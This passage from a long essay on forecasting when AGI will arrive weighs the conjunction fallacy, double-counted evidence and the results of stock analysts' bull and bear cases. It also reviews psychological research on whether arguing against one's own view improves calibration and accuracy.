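Bulls are more prone to a different error, which is to find a story more probable because it is detailed. A story in which a company automates its programmers, then its researchers, and then reaches AGI in 2029 can't be more probable than the bare claim that AGI will arrive in 2029. The claim is true whenever the whole story is, and it would also be true if AGI arrived that year in any of many other ways. The story can still seem more believable because it explains how AGI would arrive.

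Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with several examples. In one, from 1982, they asked a group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first, even though the second event is a special case of the first. The break in relations seemed more likely because the invasion gave a reason for it.

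Detailed AGI scenarios contain far more than two events. If a scenario has ten events and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Readers may still raise their forecasts because the scenario is vivid, and experiments have found that merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more probable. A scenario is a good reason to raise a forecast only if it reveals a route to AGI that the reader had overlooked or underrated.

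People who judge a scenario as a whole tend to overestimate its probability, while people who estimate each step and multiply can easily underestimate it, an error called the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can try both methods on the same scenario and compare the results. If the scenario felt 40% likely but the steps multiply to 5%, at least one estimate needs to change, though the comparison alone doesn't show which.

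Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as against B is:

P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

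According to the theory, support usually grows when a description spells out its parts. Tversky and Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. On average, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three answers added up to 73%. Both descriptions covered the same deaths, but naming specific causes reminded people of possibilities they had not thought of when given only the general phrase.

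Bull and bear cases are particularly open to this effect because one is often much more detailed than the other. Suppose "AGI by 2030" has a support of 3 and "no AGI by 2030" has a support of 7, so the judged probability of AGI by 2030 is 30%. If a bull then describes three routes to early AGI whose support totals 5, the probability rises to 5 ÷ 12, or 42%, without any new evidence. If a bear then lists a chip shortage, a missing ability, a coordinated pause and a war as possible causes of delay, and the support for "no AGI by 2030" rises to 12, the probability falls to 5 ÷ 17, or 29%.

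### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios for separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given which case is right. Suppose a bull offers three arguments, each citing evidence that is three times as probable under the bull case as under the bear case. Starting from equal weights, multiplying all three ratios gives odds of 27 to 1, a weight of 0.96 on the bull case and a forecast of 58% for 2030. But if all three arguments rest on the same measurement, they count as only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 3 to 1, the weight is 0.75 and the forecast is 46%.

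Much of the evidence for short timelines overlaps in this way. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, so a writer who lists the estimate and the new dates as separate arguments counts the estimate twice. BlueDot lists both growing time horizons and experts' shift to earlier dates, but many experts moved their dates because of the time horizons. The experts' forecasts still add some evidence, because they also reflect the experts' judgement of how much the measurements mean. If the second and third arguments each multiply the odds by 1.5 after allowing for what they share with the first, the forecast is 53%, between the two extremes.

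Bears can double count too. Several teams have found that AI does poor original research, and they used different tasks and graders, so a mistake by one team wouldn't explain the others' results. Their findings are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 had this weakness, but much weaker evidence that the next models will, because the teams tested largely the same generation. Bears also argue that AI can't judge research and can't run a business, but both weaknesses may come from a lack of quick, clear feedback. If developers solved that problem, both arguments would weaken.

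Ord and colleagues point out that adding an independent argument reduces the chance that every argument for a conclusion is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But if there is an 8% chance that the data behind both are wrong, adding the second argument only lowers the chance that every argument is flawed from 10% to slightly over 8%. A forecaster can look for this shared dependence by tracing each argument back to the measurement it came from and asking which other arguments would also fail if that measurement were wrong.

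## What happened when stock analysts wrote bull and bear cases

The most direct evidence on whether writing two opposed cases makes a forecast more accurate comes from stock analysts. They have published thousands of target prices, some with bull and bear cases and some without, and anyone can compare those targets with the share price a year later.

In December 2009, for example, Morgan Stanley's Katy Huberty published three scenarios for Apple. Her bull case, to which she gave a 25% chance, was $325 a share, and in her bear case the share price fell to $150 during 2010 (Elmer-DeWitt 2009, *Huberty*). One year of Apple's share price couldn't show whether 25% was right, so testing the format takes a large number of such reports.

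### Comparing reports with and without the two cases

In their 2015 working paper *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, Hashim and Strong tested two opposite possibilities. Working out how a company could do much better or worse than expected might help an analyst set a more accurate target price. Or analysts might add bull and bear cases to protect themselves, so that when a target turns out wrong, they can say the share price still ended up between the two values.

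No database recorded bull and bear values, so Hashim and Strong read reports on US shares from 2008 and 2009 and entered the figures by hand. They ended up with 7,692 reports by 964 analysts at 55 firms. Of these, 2,421 gave bull and bear values and 5,271 didn't. They measured each target's error like this:

error = |target price − share price at the end of the forecast period| ÷ share price when the report came out

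If a share costs $100, the target is $120 and the share ends the year at $80, the error is 40%.

The average error was 49.6% for reports with both cases and 55.2% for reports without them. The medians were much closer, at 41.9% and 43.6%, and that difference could easily be chance. The reports with both cases therefore seem to have had fewer very large errors, rather than being more accurate generally.

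This simple comparison isn't fair, because analysts may have written the two cases mainly for companies that were easier or harder to forecast. Hashim and Strong dealt with this in two steps. The first was matching, in which they compared reports that included both cases with reports that didn't but had been about equally likely to. They estimated that likelihood from facts about the company and the analyst, such as the company's size and the analyst's experience.

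The second step was a difference-in-differences calculation, which allows for some analysts being worse forecasters and some companies being harder to forecast. It uses four groups of reports:

| Average target-price error | Companies that got bull and bear cases | Companies that didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who used the format in at least one report | 48.9% | 72.9% | −24.0 points |
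| Analysts who never used it | 49.0% | 61.3% | −12.4 points |

Only the reports behind the 48.9% contain both cases. The analysts who wrote them were 24 percentage points more accurate on those companies than on others. But those companies were also easier to forecast, since analysts who never used the format were 12.4 points more accurate on them. The remaining 11.6 points are the estimated effect of the format. Without the format, the error would have been 60.5% instead of 48.9%, or 23.7% higher. The standard error is 4.4 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect of about 3 to 20 points.

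### Why selection may explain part of the result

On the same companies, analysts who wrote both cases had an average error of 48.9%, compared with 49.0% for analysts who never did. The estimated benefit comes from the first group's much larger average error on other companies, 72.9%. The estimate is based on the assumption that these analysts were weaker forecasters and that the format raised their accuracy to the other analysts' level.

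That may be right, but analysts might be more likely to write bull and bear cases for the companies they know best or work hardest on. They would then be more accurate on those companies even if writing the cases made no difference. The calculation adjusts for analysts who are less accurate overall and for companies that are hard for everyone to forecast, but not for analysts who are particularly good at forecasting certain companies.

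Hashim and Strong also looked at which analysts chose to use the format. Analysts were more likely to include both cases if their bank had recently helped the company raise money, or if they had followed the company for longer. The first pattern fits the suspicion that analysts wanted to protect themselves when they set a flattering target, but both patterns disappeared once Hashim and Strong controlled for whether a report came from Morgan Stanley. Analysts whom big investors had voted among the best in their industry used the format less often, with or without that control.

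Morgan Stanley wrote 75% of the reports with both cases, and only 54 of its 1,871 reports lacked them, so there was very little evidence of how its analysts did without the format. Hashim and Strong say their result holds when they exclude the bank. That leaves about 600 reports with both cases, from firms where the great majority of reports lacked them, so the choice of when to write them could affect the result even more.

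Two of their checks suggest caution about the size of the effect. With matching alone, an unmeasured influence that changed the odds of an analyst including both cases by as little as 1% could undo the result, so they added the second step. They also tried a model that estimates the analyst's choice and the target's error together. With it, they estimated a benefit of 3.3 points, less than a third of the main estimate, though the model relies on strong assumptions about what drives the choice.

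All of these estimates favour the format, so it probably helped a little. A gain of a few points is easier to defend than the headline 23.7%. The sample comes from the financial crisis, when a careful bear case was probably more useful than in an ordinary year. Even with both cases, the average target missed by about half the share price.

### What the distance between the cases revealed

Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to write bull, base and bear cases since January 2007, so its reports are much less open to the objection that analysts chose where to use the cases. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?*, used these reports to study whether the distance between the bull and bear values indicates how risky a company is.

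Suppose two shares each cost $100. An analyst values the first at $60 in the bear case and $150 in the bull case, and the second at $85 and $120. If the analyst understands the risks, forecasts for the first company should miss by more. Joos and colleagues found that wider gaps between the bull and bear values went with larger valuation errors and larger changes in the companies' businesses afterwards. The gap became a better guide after the financial crisis, which they think made analysts more aware of how exposed companies were to the wider economy.

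The shape of the range was less informative. When one case was much further away than the other, later valuation errors tended to be lopsided too. But Joos and colleagues found no link between a lopsided range and later changes in the business, and concluded that the valuations reflected more than the companies' prospects.

*Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*, Joos's INSEAD Knowledge article about the research for general readers, credits scenarios with making analysts more accurate and less optimistic. The paper's abstract doesn't claim that scenarios improved accuracy. All the reports contained scenarios, so they can't show how the same analysts would have done without them. The article also reports that the base cases stayed too optimistic throughout the study period, 2007 to 2010, even after the crisis. It is safer to conclude that analysts could tell which of their forecasts were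 least reliable but kept forecasting too high.

### Where the target sits between the cases

In 2017, Joos and Piotroski looked for this optimism in the position of the target between the bear and bull values. If the share could end the year only at one value or the other, the target would imply a weight on the bull case:

implied weight on the bull case = (target − bear value) ÷ (bull value − bear value)

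If the bear value is $60 and the bull value is $140, a price target of $110 implies a 62.5% weight on the bull case, and a target of $130 implies 87.5%. Two analysts can therefore publish the same bull and bear values and still disagree about how likely the bull case is.

When analysts expected a share to rise, targets closer to the bull value tended to be followed by worse returns and larger disappointments. When they expected a fall, how close the target was to the bull value predicted neither. Joos and Piotroski concluded that a target close to the bull value mostly reflected optimism rather than knowledge that the company had an unusually good chance of a big gain.

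This is the finding most relevant to AGI forecasts. The implied weight plays the same role as w in the mixture formula, where w is the probability that the bull case is right. An analyst can describe both cases fairly and still weight them in a biased way. Readers of a Morgan Stanley report can at least calculate the weight from three published prices. A writer who presents both AGI cases and then calls the bull case "more convincing" has also weighted them, but readers have no way to check that weight.

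### Later evidence on the ranges

Chen, Li and Yang (2025), in *Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness*, studied 22,162 Morgan Stanley reports on 1,537 companies from 2007 to 2016. They used the formula above to calculate how much each analyst expected a share price to vary over the next year. The analysts' ranges implied an average volatility of about 42% a year, compared with an actual figure of about 43%. Prices in the options market, where investors can insure against large moves, implied about 46%. The analysts' ranges were about the right width on average, although the calculation unrealistically assumes only two outcomes are possible.

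Chen and colleagues also tested whether analysts could identify shares that were likely to crash, because ranges can have the right width on average without showing which companies are riskiest. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 20% within a year. They set the analyst's probability of a crash to zero if the bear value was no more than 20% below the current price, and otherwise to the implied weight on the bear case.

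When they used this number alone, a typical increase in it (one standard deviation) raised the predicted chance of a crash by 4.4 percentage points. When they added option prices and other known warning signs, the effect dropped to 1.2 points. So the analysts knew something that the market's own measures missed, but most of the information in their bear cases was available elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether writing the cases made target prices more accurate. Hashim and Strong's comparison is still much more direct evidence on that question.

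Developers have also built trading software in which one language model argues the bull case for a share and another argues the bear case. High returns from such a system wouldn't show that the opposed roles help, because returns also depend on the models, the data, the trading rules and what the market did. To test whether the roles help, someone would have to run the same system over the same period with both models acting as neutral analysts, using the same amount of computing power.

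### How far the findings carry over to AGI

Nobody can repeat Hashim and Strong's test on AGI, because AGI is a single event and people disagree about its definition. With stocks, thousands of share price targets can be checked every year against closing prices that nobody disputes.

Target-price errors in their sample had a standard deviation of 46.5 points. Suppose researchers randomly told half of a group of analysts to write both cases. By a rough calculation, if the true benefit was 11.6 points, the researchers would need about 250 targets in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true benefit was 3.3 points, they would need about 3,000 in each half. They could collect that many forecasts about next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue, but not about the year AGI arrives.

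The studies also tested a stricter format than most AGI writers use. *Morgan Stanley's Risk-Reward Views* (Weyns, Hurewitz and colleagues, 2011), written by the format's designers, says the scenarios should cover the full range of plausible outcomes, which two one-sided arguments about AGI need not do. Hashim and Strong excluded reports that gave scenarios but no target price, so their result provides no evidence for comparing bull and bear cases without making a forecast.

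The worry that bull and bear cases give forecasters cover applies even more strongly to AGI. If a writer's bull case is 2030 and the bear case is 2050, almost any outcome in the next 25 years will look like something the writer allowed for. Clients can still compare a stock analyst's target with the actual price, but an AGI writer has to publish probabilities for particular dates before readers can make the same kind of check.

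The finding about width is less likely to carry over. Analysts could use a share's past movements and option prices to judge how far it might move, and AGI forecasters have nothing comparable. AGI forecasters may also rely more on the tone of statements from AI companies, which supply much of the evidence about unreleased systems. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty and Quantitative vs. Qualitative Inputs to Analyst Risk Forecasts* reports that when the economy is more uncertain, analysts rely more on qualitative information, particularly the tone of companies' disclosures.

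Bias probably persists in AGI forecasting too. Morgan Stanley's analysts had to write a bear case every time and saw their mistakes in the market every year, but their base cases stayed too high. AGI forecasters get much less feedback, so writing the opposing case is unlikely to correct their bias. That bias could be towards expecting too much progress or too little. Stock analysts tend to be optimistic, whereas most of the groups in Todd's comparison of AI forecasts expected too little progress.

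## Whether arguing against yourself improves a forecast

Hashim and Strong couldn't assign analysts to write bull and bear cases, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. Psychologists can control when people argue against their own view and then compare their answers. But most of these experiments use trivia questions or historical dates, because researchers can check those answers immediately.

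### Listing reasons against one's own answer

People are usually too confident about general-knowledge questions. When they say they are 90% sure, they are right about 75% of the time, and when they say they are certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that people notice the evidence for the answer they prefer and neglect the evidence against it.

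Seventy-three paid volunteers answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each person chose an answer and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was.

Without the lists, the volunteers were 72.0% confident on average and got 62.9% of the answers right, so they were 9.1 percentage points overconfident. With the lists, they were 69.7% confident and got 66.9% right, which cut their overconfidence to 2.8 points. Most of that improvement came from more correct answers, and the rest from lower confidence. But the increase in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that listing reasons helps people find the right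 answer.

Everyone had answered the ordinary questions first, so practice could also have explained the result. In a second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, people showed no sign of improving with practice. This time, after choosing an answer, one group wrote only the best reason for it, another wrote only the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. All three groups then stated their confidence.

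| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Typical gap without reasons | Typical gap with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 14 points | 13 points |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 12 points | 9 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 11 points | 8 points |

The typical gap measures how far people's stated confidence was from the share of answers they got right at each confidence level. It is the square root of the calibration score that Koriat and colleagues used. The only statistically significant improvement in the table is the fall from 12 to 9 points among people who wrote a reason against their answer. Writing a reason in favour made almost no difference, probably because people think of those reasons anyway.

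The third group argued both sides, as a writer of bull and bear cases does, and Koriat and colleagues were surprised that this didn't clearly help. The typical gap narrowed by about as much as in the second group, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. That result alone would leave a benefit possible, but the researchers then asked 44 more people to write one reason for each answer before choosing, and found no improvement. Writing a single reason on each side therefore probably does little.

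What people wrote suggests why. When they gave one reason on each side, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. For example, a bull on AGI might write that computing power will keep growing quickly, then add that growth could be a bit slower than expected. A stronger opposing reason would be AI's poor judgement about research, which could delay AGI even if computing power grew as the bull expects. Some people also found it hard to argue only against themselves. Of the 66 asked to do so, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting reasons.

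A more serious problem is that, in the ratings from the first experiment, strong objections lowered confidence no more than weak ones. People's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but a correlation of zero with the strength of their first reason for the rejected answer. Having to list objections seems to have lowered confidence generally, so a bull who writes out the bear case may become slightly less bullish whether or not the bear case is any good.

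*Known Unknowns* (2015) lists prompting people to consider the alternative as one successful way to reduce overconfidence. But it doesn't always work outside the laboratory. For example, lawyers who predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases were no better calibrated after listing reasons they might fail. Their task resembled AGI forecasting much more than a trivia quiz does, because they were predicting the future and had a stake in the result.

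### Asking how one would have judged the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, wanted to change how people judge evidence while reading it. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in total. In one, people evaluated new evidence on a social issue, and in the other, they tested a guess about someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and others to consider the opposite possibility. For the new evidence, this meant asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

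People who considered the opposite showed less bias than people who tried to be fair. Both groups knew they were supposed to avoid bias, so wanting to avoid it can't explain the difference. However, the experiments measured bias rather than accuracy, and a person can treat both sides equally and still be wrong.

Forecasters can easily ask the same question about AGI evidence. A bull who cites METR's time horizons can ask whether they would have trusted the same tasks if the horizons had stopped growing. A bear who dismisses the horizons because the tasks are too tidy can ask whether they would have considered that a serious flaw if AI had failed the tasks.

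Considering the opposite can also weaken the influence of a number someone has just seen, which psychologists call an anchor. A forecaster who has read the headline "AGI 2027" may give an earlier date than one who hasn't. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it. In their second study, the effects of the anchor and of the arguments added together. The exercise therefore seems to shift the estimate away from the anchor without removing the anchor's effect.

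*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found modest effects from considering the opposite. Among people with a high anchor, those who did so rated a supplier's cost at 5.75 on average, compared with 6.21 for those who didn't, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74%. Their ratings of its service didn't clearly change. The differences in cost rating and likelihood of reuse are rather weak evidence, because neither would be statistically significant under the usual two-sided test.

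Considering the opposite may change people's answers without helping them weigh the evidence any better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such techniques, describes two simpler explanations. People may split the difference between their first view and the alternative, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle.

If arguing against yourself simply lowers confidence, it would make overconfident people more accurate and underconfident people less accurate. Suppose someone says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time. Lowering their forecasts to 75% makes them more accurate. But if someone says 70% about events that happen 90% of the time, lowering their forecasts to 60% makes them less accurate. That person needs better evidence, or more willingness to act on the evidence they have.

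Aiming for the middle is also strange when the question is about a date. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving within a year should move towards 50% only if they find a reason they had missed by writing out the case for it arriving that soon.

### Averaging a first estimate with a second one

A person can also keep both views and average them. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call this dialectical bootstrapping. The person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, makes a second estimate based on those reasons, and averages the two.

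Averaging works best when one estimate is too high and the other too low, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose an AI company will earn $100 billion next year. A forecaster first predicts $120 billion, an error of $20 billion, and then makes a second forecast:

| Second forecast | Average | Error of the average | Compared with the first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $105 billion | $5 billion | Better |
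| $50 billion | $85 billion | $15 billion | Better |
| $30 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | Worse |
| $130 billion | $125 billion | $25 billion | Worse |

The second row shows that the second forecast can be much worse than the first and still be useful. If the two errors are in opposite directions, averaging helps as long as the second error is less than three times the first. If they are in the same direction, averaging helps only if the second forecast is closer to the truth. The second forecast therefore has to rely on different assumptions. A bull who makes another forecast from the same chart of time horizons will probably repeat the mistake.

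To test this, Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel for the dates of 40 historical events between the 16th and 19th centuries. The first estimates were typically wrong by about 131 years. The researchers then asked about half of the students to assume they had been wrong and estimate again, and asked the others only for another estimate. For each question, they calculated how much closer, as a percentage, the average of a student's two estimates was to the true date than the first estimate, and then took each student's median.

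By this measure, averaging improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for students who argued against themselves and by 0.3 points for those who only guessed again. Averaging made 72% of the students who argued against themselves more accurate and 24% less accurate. Their two estimates were on opposite sides of the true date 13.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for students who only guessed again.

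White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found no advantage in arguing against oneself. Students who only guessed again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students who argued against themselves. Repeating a date counts as zero improvement, and many zeros can make the median improvement zero even when other answers improved a lot. For example, if the average of a student's two dates is worse by two years on one question and by one year on another, unchanged on a third, and better by 20 and 30 years on the last two, the median improvement is zero but the mean is 9.4 years.

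White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. The error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, and by the same amount in a third group, which Herzog and Hertwig had added to check whether the prize rules explained their result. Under the original rules, only the better of the two estimates counted for students who argued against themselves, so a bold second guess was less risky for them.

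In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) objected that people's reluctance to change an answer is real and shouldn't be removed from the analysis. They had designed the exercise to overcome that reluctance, and it did. They pointed out that two other versions of their measure supported them, but accepted that the advantage of considering the opposite depends on how one measures accuracy.

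White and Antonakis have the better argument on the practical question, because a forecaster cares about making smaller errors, not about changing more answers. Averaging two estimates from the same person reduced the original error by about 4%, but these data don't establish that arguing against oneself reduces it further. Herzog and Hertwig note that waiting before making the second estimate also seems to increase the benefit, perhaps because people forget some of what led them to the first. An AGI forecaster could therefore make a new forecast a month later without looking at the old one.

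Averaging helps less on yes-or-no questions. AGI either arrives by 2030 or it doesn't, so a 60% forecast and a 30% forecast will both be too low or both be too high. Their average, 45%, can't beat the better of the two, but it is still safer than picking one at random. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If AGI arrives by 2030, the two forecasts score 0.16 and 0.49, so picking one at random scores 0.325 on average, while the 45% forecast scores slightly better, at about 0.303. If it doesn't arrive, picking at random scores 0.225 on average, and the 45% forecast is again slightly better, at about 0.203.

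Both numbers have to be the forecaster's best guess at the time, so this method doesn't justify averaging the dates from a bull case and a bear case.

### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A forecaster has to write the two cases before weighing them, and writing a case can change what the writer believes. Tešić and Hahn, citing Derek Koehler's 1991 review among other work, report that research has consistently found that explaining an event raises confidence in it, even when the event hasn't happened. People asked to explain how a possible future event could come about consider it more likely than people who haven't explained it.

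This is probably because explaining how something would happen requires briefly supposing that it will. While people suppose it, they look for evidence that fits, interpret unclear evidence in its favour, and pay less attention to other possibilities. For example, technology companies' heavy spending on AI looks like preparation to someone explaining how AGI could arrive in 2029, and like a bubble to someone explaining how it could take until 2050. Both writers may finish more confident than they started. Support theory predicts that adding detail makes an outcome seem likelier, but here treating the outcome as true for a while may be enough.

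Writing both cases should reduce this problem, because the writer has to suppose each outcome in turn, but may not eliminate it. Someone who spends a week on the bull case and an afternoon on the bear case has spent much longer supposing that AGI is near than supposing that it is far away. The risk is greatest for people who write a detailed scenario of only one future, as professional forecasters often do, and then use it to judge how likely that future is.

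### When counterarguments are hard to find

Searching for more counterarguments can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. They asked participants to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently.

The people who listed two alternatives showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten showed more of it. People judge by how easily thoughts come to mind as well as by their content. Those who listed ten found the task difficult, and seem to have concluded that the event could hardly have gone any other way.

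Related experiments support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who tensed their brow muscles while thinking about other outcomes also considered the actual outcome more likely than people who didn't. Frowning may have made thinking feel harder, but it gave them no new information about the event. Conversely, people who struggled to list many thoughts about the actual outcome became less sure of it.

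*Debiasing the hindsight bias* used two real events, a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 thoughts about how the event could have gone differently again increased hindsight bias, compared with listing four. But when people attributed the difficulty of listing 12 to their own lack of knowledge, the bias didn't increase and tended to shrink.

All of this research concerned past events, so it doesn't prove that a long bear case makes a bull more bullish. But the mechanism could easily apply to forecasts. A software engineer who works with AI every day may think of ten reasons for early AGI in five minutes and struggle to find a fourth for late AGI. The difficulty may only mean that they haven't read much by people who disagree with them. They can avoid being misled by it by starting from published bear cases.

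The results also fit those of Koriat and colleagues, who asked people in their first experiment for every reason they could find. People wrote only about three per question across both answers. Both lines of research therefore support using a few good objections rather than a long list.

### Scenarios that raise every probability at once

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions, hoped that scenario exercises would make experts take neglected possibilities more seriously. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking them to imagine in detail several possible futures for a country such as Canada and to estimate their probabilities. The experts gave the neglected possibilities more weight, but they didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough, so their estimates could add up to well over 100%.

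The exercise affected some experts more than others. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they were also more easily misled by the scenarios because they could see something plausible in each one. Hedgehogs tended to reject any scenario that conflicted with their theory. The people most willing to take both bull and bear cases seriously may therefore also be the ones whose probabilities the exercise distorts most.

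A forecaster whose probabilities add up to more than 100% after writing the cases can partly correct them by scaling them down to total 100%. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2035, a 45% chance of arriving between 2035 and 2060, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. These add up to 130%, so dividing each by 1.3 gives 46%, 35% and 19%. This assumes that the exercise inflated all three in proportion, which it may not have, so the forecaster should also check which one grew most during the writing.

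Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method for comparing explanations, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists all the reasonable explanations of a situation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is supposed to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer.

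*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses with untrained analysts from the same group, on a task where the correct probabilities could be calculated. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a study of 50 analysts, found only mixed evidence that the method reduced bias, and the trained analysts skipped some of its steps.

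Mandel and colleagues did reduce the error, by 61%, when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts. A group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the method, but the analysts' main difficulty seems to have been turning evidence into numbers. Someone can likewise fill in a careful table of evidence for and against early AGI and still choose a poor probability.

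### What the best forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from predictions about real events. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) examines the explanations people gave for their forecasts in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The tournaments asked thousands of people hundreds of questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile by a given date.

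Karvetski and colleagues used software to score forecasters' explanations for two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means setting conflicting considerations against each other, with many "howevers". Elaborative complexity means giving several reasons for the same conclusion, with many "moreovers". The researchers expected only dialectical complexity to correlate with accuracy, because earlier research had linked elaborative complexity to greater confidence. They scored each person's first explanation on a question, to measure how people approached a new problem rather than how they revised an old answer.

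Top forecasters wrote more dialectically complex explanations and made more use of comparison classes, which are groups of similar past events that show how often something happens. For the missile question, one forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that North Korea's last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. Looking at past events is usually more reliable than speculating about motives.

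A correlation like this doesn't show that writing "however" more often makes anyone more accurate. People who know more about North Korea can probably think of more considerations on both sides, and they would forecast better even if they wrote nothing down. Careful people may both write longer explanations and check the news more often.

The tournaments also provide some experimental evidence, because their organisers randomly assigned people to training or teamwork. Both made forecasts more accurate and made people's explanations more like those of top forecasters. This evidence is more persuasive than the correlation, but still indirect. The training taught people to use comparison classes, among other things, so it could have improved their forecasts even if arguing both sides had no effect. To measure each effect separately, researchers would have to train one group only to argue both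 sides and another only to look for comparison classes.

AGI forecasters can write a bear case more easily than they can find a comparison class, because no obvious group of past events resembles the arrival of AGI. They can still find comparison classes for parts of the argument, such as how long fast growth in an industry's investment usually lasts, or how often a benchmark trend has continued for three more years.

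### When an AGI forecaster should do it

Writing the opposing case is most likely to help someone who has a strong view and hasn't spent much time on the other side, such as a person who puts AGI by 2030 at 85% after reading mostly bull cases. They should look for two or three objections that would still matter if the bull case's premises about computing power and benchmarks were true, and consider how much each should change the forecast on its own. Without that last step, they may become a little less confident without weighing the objections, as Koriat's volunteers did.

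A forecaster who has already weighed both cases and reached 35% will probably gain little from arguing against that forecast. They may even lower it a second time for objections they have already counted. They would probably gain more from waiting a month and making a new forecast from scratch.

The exercise can make a forecast worse when a forecaster explains only one future, forces out a long list of weak objections, or writes so many scenarios that their probabilities no longer add up to 100%. A forecaster can catch the last mistake by summing the probabilities. The other two are harder to notice because the forecaster feels they have thought hard about the question.

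Even when arguing against yourself works, the benefit is probably modest, and another person's estimate may help more. When Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's first estimate with one from a randomly chosen fellow student, accuracy improved by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for students who argued against themselves. The exact sizes are doubtful because they use the measure that White and Antonakis criticised, but the two students' estimates also fell on opposite sides of the true date more often (17.6% of the time, compared with 13.6%). A real opponent knows things the forecaster doesn't and makes different mistakes.

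## Whether opposing advocates help the people who judge between them

Readers of the AGI debate are often like a jury, because people like Daniel Kokotajlo and Gary Marcus have spent years on opposite sides of it. Each advocate has a reason to find the evidence the other leaves out, and a forecaster arguing alone may not have that reason. But readers may also side with whoever argues better.

### When competition brings out the facts

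*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when competition between rival parties to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. In the model, the parties know facts that the decision-maker doesn't. They can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

A sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may need to hear from only one side. Suppose an AI company runs ten tests on a new model and publishes the seven best results. A reader who knows there were ten tests, and that the company wants to look good, will assume the other three went terribly. The company then gains by publishing the best of those three, and the same reasoning applies to the next one, until only the worst result is left and withholding it no longer helps. But a reader who doesn't know about the other three tests will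 judge the model by the seven published results alone.

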